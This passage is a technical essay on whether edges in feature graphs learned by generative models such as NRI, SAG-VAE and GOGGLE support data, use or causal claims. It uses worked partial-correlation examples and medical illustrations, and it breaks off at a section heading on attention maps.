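# When a graph of feature relations learned by a model can be trusted

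## What a learned feature graph is and what an edge can claim

A feature graph is a diagram of the variables in a dataset, with a line, or edge, between any two that depend on each other. A feature is one measured variable, such as a column of a table, the expression level of a gene, or the trajectory of a particle. Statisticians have long estimated such graphs with methods built for the purpose. In recent years, machine-learning researchers have also built models that produce a graph as a by-product of learning to generate or predict data. Each model contains a matrix with one number for each pair of features, which people interpret as showing which features depend on each other. The matrix taken from the trained model is the learned graph. The true graph is the one that generated the data, and people rarely know it outside simulations.

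In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) fitted a Bayesian network to the general-practice records of 122,328 people in the UK. They used 23 features relevant to heart disease, including age, smoking status, blood pressure, diagnoses and prescriptions. In a Bayesian network, each feature has a probability distribution that depends only on the features with arrows into it. Sampling from the network generates records for synthetic patients. The network can also be drawn as a graph of the features, in which links that were consistent across repeated samples of the records are black and the others are grey.

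A doctor can't draw the same kind of conclusion from every link. Tucker and colleagues interpreted the links they found in different ways. Steroids and lupus are linked because doctors treat lupus with steroids. Smoking and severe mental illness go together in many studies, though the link "may not be causal". The link between region and impotence surprised them, and they suggest that regional differences in smoking rates may explain it. They found no clear link between blood pressure and treatment for blood pressure.

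The doctor could want an edge to support any of three claims, and it can support one without supporting the others. The data claim is that the two columns depend on each other in the records, beyond what the other columns account for. The use claim is that the model's output depends on information passed along that edge, which matters if she wants to know how the model works. The causal claim is that changing one feature in the world would change the other, which she needs if she wants to treat a patient.

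### Correlation and conditional independence

A graph of $p$ features can be written as a $p \times p$ table, the adjacency matrix, whose entry $(i, j)$ describes the edge between features $i$ and $j$. The entries are ones and zeros in a binary matrix and strengths, commonly between 0 and 1, in a weighted one. To draw a weighted matrix as a graph, someone has to choose a cut-off for which edges to include. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) compares a binary true graph with weighted matrices extracted from trained models. The true graph is symmetric, but the weighted matrices need not be, since a model can rely more on $i$ when it computes $j$ than on $j$ when it computes $i$.

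What should a zero in the true graph mean? Zero correlation is the obvious candidate, and a chain of three features, $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$, shows why it fails. Let $x_0$ be a standard normal variable, and let

$$x_1 = 0.8\,x_0 + 0.6\,e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.6\,e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent standard normal noise. Every feature then has variance 1 and neighbours correlate at 0.8. The two ends correlate at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, although $x_0$ reaches $x_2$ only through $x_1$. Anyone who drew an edge wherever the correlation passed 0.5 would join all three.

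Partial correlation removes the detour. It is the correlation left between two features once the linear influence of a third has been taken out of both:

$$\rho_{02\cdot 1} = \frac{\rho_{02} - \rho_{01}\rho_{12}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{01}^2)(1-\rho_{12}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0.$$

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third feature | Edge in the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0, x_1$ | 0.80 | 0.62 | yes |
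| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.80 | 0.62 | yes |
| $x_0, x_2$ | 0.64 | 0 | no |

Once $x_1$ is known, learning $x_0$ adds no information about $x_2$, so $x_0$ and $x_2$ are conditionally independent given $x_1$. Dubbeldam and colleagues use a missing edge to mean this: the two features carry no information about each other once the values of all the others are known. For jointly normal data, zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence. For other data, the partial correlation can be zero while a nonlinear dependence remains, because it measures only linear relations.

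This definition makes the edge between region and impotence harder to explain, because smoking status was one of the 23 features and the network had a separate link between smoking and impotence. If region mattered only through smoking, and the smoking column captured smoking fully, then region and impotence would be conditionally independent and the edge should be missing. Smoking could still explain the edge if the column is a crude record of how much people smoked. In the chain, suppose that an instrument records $x_1$ with an added error of variance 0.25. The recorded value's correlation with each neighbour drops to about 0.72, while the ends still correlate at 0.64 and their partial correlation given the recorded value rises from 0 to 0.26. The recorded data now contain a real dependency between the ends that a better instrument would remove. The data claim therefore always depends on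 which columns were collected and how well they were measured.

### Why an edge may have no direction

The graph in the table above is undirected, meaning that an edge marks a dependency and has no arrowhead. An edge in a directed causal graph is a stronger claim, since an arrow from $x_0$ to $x_1$ means that changing $x_0$ would change $x_1$. Bayesian networks also have arrows, which can be mistaken for causal ones. In a network fitted to records, the arrows only show how one large probability distribution is split into smaller pieces, and often more than one split works.

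For the chain $x_0 \to x_1 \to x_2$ the split is $p(x_0)\,p(x_1 \mid x_0)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$. By the rule for conditional probability, $p(x_0)\,p(x_1 \mid x_0)$ equals $p(x_1)\,p(x_0 \mid x_1)$. Substituting gives

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_0 \mid x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1),$$

which is the split for a common cause, $x_0 \leftarrow x_1 \to x_2$. The same step applied again reverses the whole chain. All three graphs therefore describe the same distributions, and in all three the ends are conditionally independent given the middle. With the numbers used earlier, a common cause that drives each end with strength 0.8 produces exactly the correlations in the table, so a million more rows would not separate the two stories.

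An experiment would distinguish the chain from the common cause. If we raise $x_0$ by one unit from outside, $x_2$ rises by 0.64 on average in the chain but does not move under a common cause. The lupus link has the same problem on a smaller scale, because data on the two features alone fit an arrow from lupus to steroids as well as one from steroids to lupus. The doctor knows the direction because she knows why people take steroids.

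Data can reveal the direction of both arrows in one arrangement, where $x_0$ and $x_2$ are independent causes of $x_1$. The two causes are uncorrelated, but they become dependent once $x_1$ is known, because when an effect is present and one cause is absent, the other cause becomes more likely. If each correlates with $x_1$ at 0.6, their partial correlation given $x_1$ is about −0.56. In an undirected graph, the two causes therefore get an edge between them even though neither affects the other, because they are not conditionally independent given the rest. Dubbeldam and colleagues add these edges when they turn a directed graph into an undirected one to test models against. A correct edge in an undirected graph can thus join two features that neither affect each other nor share a cause.

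Timing and background knowledge determine the direction of many of the remaining arrows. For example, a patient's blood pressure can't change their age. Some statistical methods determine the direction of others by making assumptions about the shape of the noise or of the relations, so the conclusion depends partly on those assumptions.

### Where the graph sits in a model

A generative model learns to produce new rows that resemble the rows it trained on. A variational autoencoder, one common kind, has an encoder that compresses each row into a set of random numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the row from them. To generate a new row, the user draws fresh numbers and runs only the decoder. Wang, Deng and Ivanov (2019), in *SAG-VAE*, added a hidden adjacency matrix shared by all rows and made the decoder work along its edges. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *GOGGLE*, learn the relations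 between a table's columns together with the functions that generate those columns. Wang and colleagues report that their model approximately retrieves known edges, which is evidence for a data claim. They also report that its matrices look structured and so give "intuitive interpretability of the models", which comes closer to a use claim. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. The benchmark study *TabStruct* (2025) finds GOGGLE's synthetic tables of limited use for later prediction tasks and hypothesizes that the learned matrix misses the true conditional independences.

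Message passing is the computation that puts such a matrix to work. Each feature is a node with a state, a list of numbers $h_i$, and in each round, or layer, every node updates its state from the states of the nodes it is linked to. Dubbeldam and colleagues write the general form as

$$h_i^{(l)} = \phi\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \psi\big(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}, A_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

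Here $\psi$ computes a message from node $j$ to node $i$ and can scale it by the edge strength $A_{ij}$, $\bigoplus$ pools the messages, for instance by adding them, and $\phi$ combines the result with the node's old state. In models for tables, the neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$ are usually all the other features, because nobody knows the graph in advance, and training adjusts the strengths. On the chain, the first round brings $x_2 $ information from $x_1$ only. The second round brings it information that started at $x_0$, even though no edge connects $x_0$ and $x_2$. A model's output can therefore depend on a feature when the direct edge to it is missing, so a use claim has to be about the edge itself.

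Attention is the corresponding step in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which researchers also apply to tables. For each feature $i$ the network computes a score $s_{ij}$ against every feature $j$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})},$$

and rebuilds the state of $i$ as a mixture of information from all the features in those proportions. The matrix of weights is the attention map. A table has a fixed number of columns, so the map can have the same shape as an adjacency matrix, and Dubbeldam and colleagues accordingly treat it as an implicit graph, in contrast to the explicit matrix $A$ of a message-passing model. Unlike $A$, the weights are computed afresh for each row of data, and a transformer has several maps in each of its layers, so getting one graph out of it already takes some averaging.

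### Where the claims come apart

An edge can correctly describe a relation in the data that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a US health survey of 25,535 people, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then scored the features with two versions of Shapley values, a method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit. The version that keeps them gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use. A graph of this survey would very likely join body mass index to waist circumference, since they measure much the same thing. The data claim for that edge would be sound, but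 the use claim would be false because the model does not use body mass index.

Supporting a use claim requires intervening on the model and observing its output, usually by ablation, which removes or neutralises a part, here an edge. Chen and colleagues did something similar with features instead of edges. They trained a model of loan default and reset applicants' features to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the feature ranking that ignores correlations than when they followed the one that keeps them. This is good evidence about the lender's model but little evidence about what makes people default. The ranking that keeps correlations did better when the aim was to find the real causes of an outcome. Using gene expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and this ranking recovered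 more of the 40. Their regression tended to pick only a few genes from each correlated group, so a gene's absence from the model was weak evidence that it didn't affect the response.

The chain is also enough to show the opposite case, in which a model uses a feature without a corresponding dependency in the data. Dubbeldam and colleagues point out that a model could learn to predict $x_2$ directly from $x_0$, though no true edge joins them. The best linear prediction of $x_2$ is $0.8\,x_1$, with a mean squared error of 0.36. A model that computes $0.64\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_0$ instead has an error of 0.374, only 4 per cent worse. An ablation would confirm that this model's output depends on $x_0$, even though the true graph has no such edge. Because the training loss counts only prediction error, it puts little pressure on the model to remove that edge.

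A data claim therefore needs evidence from outside the model: a true graph known by construction, an independent measurement of the relation, or at least a test of conditional dependence on fresh data. Much of the literature offers less. Dubbeldam and colleagues found that researchers typically display a learned matrix for a real dataset and argue from the column names that its edges make sense. Tucker and colleagues also checked their links against published medicine, though they reported the links that surprised them, which many researchers don't. This check is weak evidence because 23 features make 253 pairs, and a knowledgeable reader could find a plausible explanation for a fair number of the pairs that the network left unlinked.

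Realistic output also isn't enough to show that a model has learned the right relations between features. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) trained four generative models on a simulated cohort of 50,000 patients, and all four reproduced the overall distribution of each column. They then ran the same graph-search algorithm on the original and synthetic records. For three of the models, only 29 to 41 per cent of the edges found in the synthetic records matched edges found in the originals. The fourth did best, scoring 0.62 out of 1 for the presence of edges and 0.52 for their direction. The direction score may be lower partly because a missing edge can't have the right direction.

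Causal claims can fail even when the other two hold. In hospital records of pneumonia patients, those with asthma died less often than the rest. The dependency was real, and according to *Ten quick tips for deep learning in biology*, a guide for researchers, a neural network trained on the records had learned to use it for prediction. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* explains that hospitals were more likely to admit patients with asthma to intensive care at once, and that they would have been much less likely to survive if sent home without treatment. In a sense asthma did lower their risk, because it led to intensive care. But a doctor deciding whom to send home is changing the treatment, not the asthma, and the edge would wrongly suggest that asthma is a reason to send a patient home. A causal claim therefore has to specify which change it is about,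 such as a change in asthma or a change in treatment.

A missing edge is no safer as a guide to action. Tucker and colleagues suggest that blood pressure and its treatment showed no clear link because the blood pressure column mixes normal and high readings. It may also be that doctors prescribe the drugs to people with high blood pressure, the drugs lower it, and the two effects roughly cancel in a snapshot. Records sometimes contain clues about these treatment decisions. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, an analysis of pneumonia records from 1989, reports that the risk of death jumps at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, where untreated risk would probably rise smoothly. The paper interprets the jumps as a sign that doctors changed treatment at those levels. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption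 about untreated patients, whom the records do not contain. A randomised trial would test the causal claim directly. Without one, the doctor needs a defensible account of who received which treatment and why.

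## How generative models infer a graph and what its edges mean

A generative model can learn a graph without being shown a correct one. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with moving objects. In one of its simulations, five or ten particles bounce around in a box, and a spring joins each pair with probability one half. The model receives only the particles' positions and velocities at 49 time steps. It infers which pairs have a spring, then uses the inferred graph to predict the motion. Training provides information about the springs only through the prediction error, which should be larger when the graph is wrong.

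### From trajectories to edge types

Neural Relational Inference (NRI) is a variational autoencoder whose hidden code is a graph. Each feature is the whole trajectory of one particle, $x_i$. The encoder has no graph to start from, so it compares every particle with every other:

$$h_j^1 = f_{\text{emb}}(x_j), \qquad h_{(i,j)}^1 = f_e^1([h_i^1, h_j^1]),$$

$$h_j^2 = f_v^1\Big(\sum_{i \neq j} h_{(i,j)}^1\Big), \qquad h_{(i,j)}^2 = f_e^2([h_i^2, h_j^2]).$$

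Each $f$ is a small neural network, and the square brackets join two lists of numbers end to end. The first line summarises each trajectory and compares the summaries pair by pair. The second line adds up the comparisons that involve particle $j$, then compares the pairs again using these sums. If the encoder stopped after the first line, its score for a pair would depend on those two trajectories alone. When springs connect particles 0–1–2 in a chain, the end particles move in related ways because both pull on the middle one. The encoder needs the middle trajectory to distinguish this from a spring between the ends.

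The last step produces $K$ scores for each pair, one for each edge type, and a softmax turns them into probabilities $q(z_{ij} \mid x)$. With two types, one can come to mean "spring" and the other "no spring".

The decoder should then work on a definite graph, but definite choices are a problem for training. A network learns by small adjustments that lower its error, and a hard choice between two edge types usually stays the same when the scores change slightly. NRI therefore draws a softened choice, using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

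$$z_{ij} = \text{softmax}\big((h_{(i,j)}^2 + g)/\tau\big).$$

Here $g$ is a list of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise to the scores and picking the type with the largest total selects each type with exactly its softmax probability. The formula replaces the pick with proportions, which move closer to 0 and 1 as the temperature $\tau$ falls. Suppose the scores are 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, which makes the edge's probability 0.73, and the noise happens to be 0.2 and 0.6. At $\tau = 0.5$, the value Kipf and colleagues used, the draw is 77 per cent edge and 23 per cent no edge. At $\tau = 0.1$ it would be more than 99 per cent edge. They switch to discrete types for testing, so in the physics simulations the decoder is trained on blends of types but tested on discrete ones.

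The decoder predicts each particle's next state from the current states of all the particles:

$$\tilde h_{(i,j)}^t = \sum_k z_{ij,k}\, \tilde f_e^k([x_i^t, x_j^t]), \qquad \mu_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + \tilde f_v\Big(\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde h_{(i,j)}^t\Big).$$

Every edge type $k$ has its own network $\tilde f_e^k$ for computing messages. If the pair $(i, j)$ has type 2, particle $j$ receives the message that network 2 computes. The predicted state $\mu_j^{t+1}$ is the current state plus a change that depends on the sum of the messages. During training, the decoder predicts ten steps in a row from its own output, because a decoder can predict a single step nearly as well without using the graph.

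What a missing edge means depends on whether the edge type that represents it has its own network. In the spring simulations both types have one, so messages still pass along edges of the type that matches "no spring", and that type's network has to learn to make them harmless. In other experiments, Kipf and colleagues fixed the first type as a "non-edge" that carries no messages. The architecture guarantees that a missing edge carries no direct information only when the non-edge type is fixed in this way.

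### The objective and the price of an edge

Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \text{KL}[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)].$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The decoder treats each state as normally distributed around its prediction with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, so apart from a constant this term is the squared error with a minus sign, divided by $2\sigma^2$:

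$$-\sum_j \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\|x_j^t - \mu_j^t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's edge probabilities have moved from the prior $p(z)$, the probabilities assumed before any data. It is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k q(z_{ij}=k \mid x) \log \frac{q(z_{ij}=k \mid x)}{p(z_{ij}=k)}.$$

With a uniform prior, each of the $K$ edge types has prior probability $1/K$, and the penalty for a pair is $\log K$ minus the entropy of its edge probabilities. The penalty is zero when the encoder gives every type equal probability and highest when it gives one type probability 1, whichever type that is. A uniform prior over two types therefore doesn't favour sparse graphs. It amounts to assuming that both types are equally common, which was correct in the spring simulations.

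For recordings of a person walking, Kipf and colleagues used four edge types and a prior that favours few edges, with probability 0.91 for the non-edge and 0.03 for each of the others. Assigning a pair of nodes to the non-edge with certainty adds $\log(1/0.91) = 0.09$ to the loss, and assigning it to any other type with certainty adds $\log(1/0.03) = 3.51$. An edge therefore has to improve the prediction term by about 3.4 to lower the loss overall, which means reducing the total squared error by about $6.8\,\sigma^2$. The choice of $\sigma^2$ and the prior thus helps determine how many edges appear. Kipf and colleagues say they chose this prior because sparse graphs "are easier to visualize".

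The random sampling and the KL term are not always needed. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) trained one version of the model without them, using squared error alone, so each edge strength is just a number between 0 and 1. When two kinds of force acted on the particles, this version recovered the combined graph about as well as the original NRI. With three kinds, it recovered the graph less well than the original but predicted the motion better.

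Webb and colleagues also changed what an edge type stands for. With three independent forces, a pair of particles can have any of eight combinations, and NRI needs a separate type for each. Their main model instead has one graph layer per force, so it can be right about one force and wrong about another. When they trained on complex systems in the usual way, they found that the encoder could use the graph to store a compressed copy of the trajectories. Such a model can reproduce the motion it was given but can't predict what comes next. They fixed this by encoding the first half of each trajectory and predicting the second half. Without this change, edge accuracy often stayed at chance. Good reconstruction of the encoder's input is therefore poor evidence that the edges are correct.

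### What Kipf and colleagues read from their graphs

In the simulations, Kipf and colleagues compared the inferred types with the real ones and reported high accuracy on most tasks. The numbering of the types is arbitrary, so where they had not fixed one type to mean "no edge", they chose the labelling that gave the highest accuracy. This is reasonable in a test, but it can't be done on real data, where the real types are unknown. There, the model may separate the pairs into two groups correctly without indicating which group interacts.

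The meaning of an edge also varied between simulations. In the charged-particle simulation, every pair interacts and the two edge types stand for attraction and repulsion, so the graph can't show that two particles don't affect each other. The model also mislabelled a fair number of charged pairs while predicting almost as well as a decoder that had the true graph. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant charges barely affect each other, so mislabelling such a pair does little harm to the prediction.

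The walking data, the trajectories of 31 points on one person's body, had no true graph to compare with the learned one. One edge type mostly linked a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand, and which hand it favoured depended on the phase of the stride. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that this may look counter-intuitive, and note that some leading models of human motion also include links between the hands. The learned graph gave better long-range predictions than a graph connecting every point, while the skeleton, which looks like the natural graph, did rather badly. This supports a use claim about the graph as a whole, but not about the edge between the hands. The result is also compatible with a data claim, since a walker's hands swing in opposition, but a dependency that is useful for prediction needn't be direct.

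Their basketball data give less support. The five nodes were the ball and four players during a common attacking move. One edge type mostly linked the ball and the player handling it to everyone else, while the other mostly linked the remaining three players to one another. Kipf and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned "an important semantic structure". But it predicted only about as well as a fully connected model. When they fixed one type as a non-edge, the model used the other type for every pair. The two edge types therefore distinguish kinds of relation, and neither means that a relation is absent.

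### A shared graph for static data

Trajectories give NRI many observations of the same particles in a single example. A row of a table has only one value for each feature. SAG-VAE, the model by Wang and colleagues, combines information from all the rows into a single undirected graph. Its encoder produces edge probabilities for each row $X_i$, and the model averages the softened draws over the $m$ rows:

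$$q(A_{st} \mid X) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Gumbel-softmax}\big(\phi(A_{st} \mid X_i)\big).$$

A second part of the encoder compresses each row into hidden numbers $Z$, called latents, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder. The objective has the same reconstruction term as before and two KL terms, one for $Z$ and one for $A$. Wang and colleagues separate the KL terms by treating $Z$ and $A$ as independent given the data, which they describe as an approximation.

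The KL term for the graph is a sum over $n^2 - n$ pairs, and they found that it could dominate the objective, so they divided it by that number. In a graph of 64 features the divisor is 4,032, and the same division would reduce NRI's penalty of 3.4 for an edge to less than 0.001. The prior therefore has far less influence on each edge than one would expect from the formula.

The decoder builds the features from $Z$ in several layers. Leaving out some learned weights, the basic step in each layer is

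$$H^{(l+1)} = \big(\lambda \bar H^{(l)} + \tilde A H^{(l)}\big) W^{(l)}.$$

The matrix $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from each feature to itself, rescaled so that features with many neighbours don't get outsized values. The term $\bar H$ is an attention step among neighbours only. Its weight $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the network uses only the plain graph at first.

Wang and colleagues tested SAG-VAE's graph on a well-known social network of karate club members, using features they had generated by passing information between neighbours. SAG-VAE had a precision of 0.616, the share of its edges that were true, and a recall of 0.558, the share of true edges it found. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.586, while the baselines scored between 0.223 and 0.243. The club has 34 members and 78 ties, so linking every pair would give a precision of 0.139 and an F1 score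 of 0.244, slightly higher than any baseline's. SAG-VAE clearly learned something about the ties, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat a good method for estimating graphs.

On three other graphs with known edges, the gaps were smaller:

| Graph | Nodes | SAG-VAE, F1 | Dot product of the features, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 64 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| Coil-rag | 6 | 0.800 | 0.714 |
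| Enzymes | 18 | 0.423 | 0.410 |

The dot product is a simple similarity score that needs no training. Six nodes make only 15 pairs, and finding one more true edge can raise an F1 score from 0.714 to 0.800. Wang and colleagues took one sub-graph from each dataset and don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs, so these results are weak evidence that SAG-VAE does better. They also set the prior to each graph's edge density, arguing that people are likely to know this in practice. That may be true for some networks, but someone with a table of medical records usually doesn't know what share of the pairs should have an edge.

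The images of handwritten digits and clothes had no true graph to compare against, and Wang and colleagues judged the learned matrices by looking at them. They concede that the reason for each connection isn't easy to interpret and that they may have no metric for this. But they find the matrices "properly organized" and attribute SAG-VAE's resistance to noise to this structure. Their evidence is that SAG-VAE restored damaged images better than a similar model with no links between pixels. This shows that links help, but showing that these particular links help would also require a comparison with a model that has random links or one that joins neighbouring pixels.

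### Graphs for generating tables

Liu and colleagues designed GOGGLE for tables with mixed column types and few rows. Most deep generative models for tables let every column influence every other from the start, but relations in real processes are often sparse. GOGGLE learns such relations through message passing. According to the paper's abstract, users can also regularise the learned relations, for example by discouraging superfluous ones, and add prior knowledge.

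The abstract reports that, on real datasets, the synthetic data are realistic and the model can exploit domain knowledge in later tasks. Neither result comes from comparing the learned graph with a true one. If a doctor tells the model that age affects blood pressure and the edge then appears in the matrix, the edge isn't independent evidence that she was right. *TabStruct* also reports that the official implementation can be unstable and may fail to converge on tables with more than about 10,000 rows. Anyone interpreting a matrix from a large table should first check that training converged and that a second run gives much the same matrix.

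Lee and Min (2025), in *CG-TGAN*, use a learned matrix in a different kind of generative model, in which a generator produces rows and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. All pairs of columns start with the same weight, and training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the model. The losses reward convincing rows and correct prediction of a target column, but none penalises an edge. Lee and Min compare their model with others on seven datasets by how useful the synthetic rows are for training classifiers and regression models, and by how well the rows protect privacy. They present the matrix as a way around not knowing how the columns relate. They don't claim that it discovers those relations, so it is reasonable that they don't test whether it does.

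### Why the decoder's wiring can differ from the dependencies in its samples

In SAG-VAE, the decoder's edges determine which latents go into which feature. Even a perfectly recovered graph of those edges may be the wrong graph for a claim about how the features themselves relate in the data. The following example uses three features and no real data.

Let $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent normal latents with variance 1, and let the decoder's wiring be the chain 0–1–2. In one round of message passing, each feature adds its own latent to those of its neighbours:

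$$x_0 = z_0 + z_1, \qquad x_1 = z_0 + z_1 + z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_1 + z_2.$$

The variances are 2, 3 and 2. The covariance of $x_0$ and $x_2$ is 1, because they share $z_1$, and each of them has covariance 2 with $x_1$. The correlations are therefore $\rho_{02} = 1/2$ and $\rho_{01} = \rho_{12} = 2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$, and the partial correlation of the two ends is

$$\rho_{02 \cdot 1} = \frac{1/2 - 2/3}{1 - 2/3} = -0.5.$$

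| Pair | Edge in the wiring | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0, x_1$ | yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| $x_0, x_2$ | no | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The −0.5 arises because $x_1$ is the sum of the three latents. If $x_1 = 3$, for example, then $x_0 = 3 - z_2$ and $x_2 = 3 - z_0$. A larger $z_0$ leaves less of the total for $z_2$, so $x_2$ gives information about $x_0$ even when $x_1$ is known, and the dependency graph of these samples has all three edges.

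This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. With the rescaling that SAG-VAE applies to its adjacency matrix, the partial correlation would be −0.6. If the decoder in the illustration repeats the same round of message passing, the partial correlation becomes −0.89, so adding a layer can strengthen a dependency that has no edge in the graph. A real decoder's nonlinear steps and learned weights would change these values but would not generally make them zero.

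The wiring can also link features that are independent in the data. Let $x_0 = z_0 + z_1$ and $x_1 = z_1 - z_0$. The wiring links these features in both directions, but their covariance is $1 - 1 = 0$, and they are jointly normal, so they are independent. This requires an exact cancellation, which is probably rare in trained models. Near-cancellations seem more likely, and they leave a strong edge in the wiring but only a weak dependency in the data.

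In the previous section's chain, the missing edge did mean conditional independence, because $x_2$ depended on the final value of $x_1$ plus its own independent noise. Here the features mix shared latents, so a missing edge doesn't guarantee conditional independence.

NRI is closer to the first case, because its edges carry observed states from one time step to the next, and its decoder gives each particle independent noise. If the graph has a true non-edge from $i$ to $j$, then in the decoder for the physics simulations the next state of $j$ is independent of the current state of $i$, given the graph and the current states of every particle except $i$. This independence holds over one step, but not necessarily over whole trajectories. In a chain 0–1–2, both ends influence the middle, so conditioning on the middle particle's full path makes the paths of the two ends dependent, as with any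 two causes of a common effect.

In the karate club test, Wang and colleagues generated the features with a two-layer graph network similar to SAG-VAE's own decoder, and counted that network's connections as the true graph. A method that correctly estimated conditional dependencies would probably have linked many pairs of features that share a neighbour but have no tie, and the test would have counted those links as errors. The score of 0.586 is therefore evidence that SAG-VAE can partly recover the connections when the data come from a process like its decoder. It is little evidence about how SAG-VAE would perform on a hospital table, where nobody knows whether the columns arose in that way.

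CG-TGAN has a further complication, because its discriminator uses the inverse of the learned matrix. Lee and Min justify this by noting that the generator and the discriminator map in opposite directions. But a matrix and its inverse generally have zeros in different places. For the chain above, with each feature also linked to itself,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

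In CG-TGAN, the generator's matrix has no edge between 0 and 2, while the discriminator's has one with weight −1. A use claim about CG-TGAN would therefore have to specify whether it refers to the generator or the discriminator.

### Choices that change the picture

Drawing a trained model's graph involves several decisions, some made in the model's design and the rest by the reader.

| Model | One graph for each | Entries | Same in both directions | Pressure towards few edges |
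|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRI | trajectory | edge types | not required | optional, through the prior |
| Webb and colleagues, version without sampling | trajectory | strengths from 0 to 1 | not required | none |
| SAG-VAE | dataset | probabilities | yes | prior set to the known edge density in the graph tests |
| CG-TGAN | dataset | weights | at the start of training | none |

**Threshold.** In the illustration above, the absolute partial correlations are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.6 yields the chain and a cut-off of 0.4 yields the triangle. Someone who expected the chain and tried 0.6 first would think the data had confirmed it. It is safer to fix the cut-off before looking at the graph, or to show how the graph changes over a range of cut-offs. If weights can be negative, the reader also has to apply the cut-off to their absolute values, or strong negative relations disappear.

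**Sparsity.** A sparsity prior or penalty acts like a threshold during training. Suppose the data favour one edge type over the non-edge by 20 to 1. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the edge is nearly certain. With NRI's prior for the walking data, the odds become $20 \times 0.03$ to $0.91$, or about 2 to 3, and the pair ends up without an edge. The data would have to favour the edge by about 30 to 1 to make the two equally likely. A missing edge in such a graph can therefore mean that the evidence was too weak to overcome the prior or penalty, which is different from conditional independence. Kipf and colleagues found that two and four edge types gave almost identical results on the walking data, so predictive accuracy did not determine which graph to show. They preferred the sparse graph with four types because it was easier to interpret.

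When a matrix has different entries in its two directions, the reader has to symmetrise it, merging each pair of entries into one value, before comparing it with an undirected graph. With entries of 0.7 and 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.3, the larger value and the average, 0.4, both give an edge, but the smaller value does not. Keeping the larger value helps avoid missing relations, while keeping the smaller one helps avoid false edges. The disagreement is worth checking before merging because it can reveal errors. Springs act on both of their ends, so if a model assigns a spring from $i$ to $j$ and none from $j$ to $i$, one of the two must be wrong. NRI doesn't force the directions to agree, so its users can make this check without knowing the true graph.

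**One graph or many.** SAG-VAE's average for a pair can be 0.5 because the encoder gives the edge a probability near 0.5 in every row, or because it gives a probability near 1 in half the rows and near 0 in the rest. The second case might occur in a table that mixes treated and untreated patients, and a single graph would hide the difference between the two groups. Similarly, Kipf and colleagues found that the graph for their walking data changed with the phase of the stride, and they got much better predictions by inferring it again at every time step. An edge type that links mainly to one hand and then to the other would show moderate links to both if it were averaged over the stride.

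Inferring a separate graph for each example has a weakness when the data are static. Observations over 49 time steps can show whether two particles influence each other, but a single row can't show whether two columns depend on each other. An encoder that assigns a graph to one patient must therefore rely on what it learned from other patients with similar values. Testing such a graph means collecting the patients to whom the encoder gives a certain edge, then checking on fresh records whether the two features depend on each other within that group.

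## Why an attention weight is not yet an edge

NRI and SAG-VAE each contain a matrix meant to be a graph, but a transformer trained on a table has only attention maps. Anyone who wants a graph from the transformer has to build one from those maps, assuming that a large weight means a strong relation.

In each layer, the network turns the state of every feature into three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The queries and keys give the scores, which a softmax turns into the weights $a_{ij}$, and the weights determine how the values mix:

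$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The network usually adds $o_i$ to the old state of feature $i$, a shortcut called a skip connection, so a feature keeps its own information even if it gives itself no weight. Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. The target, the column to be predicted, often has a position of its own in the map, with a row of weights on the other features.

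### From many maps to one graph

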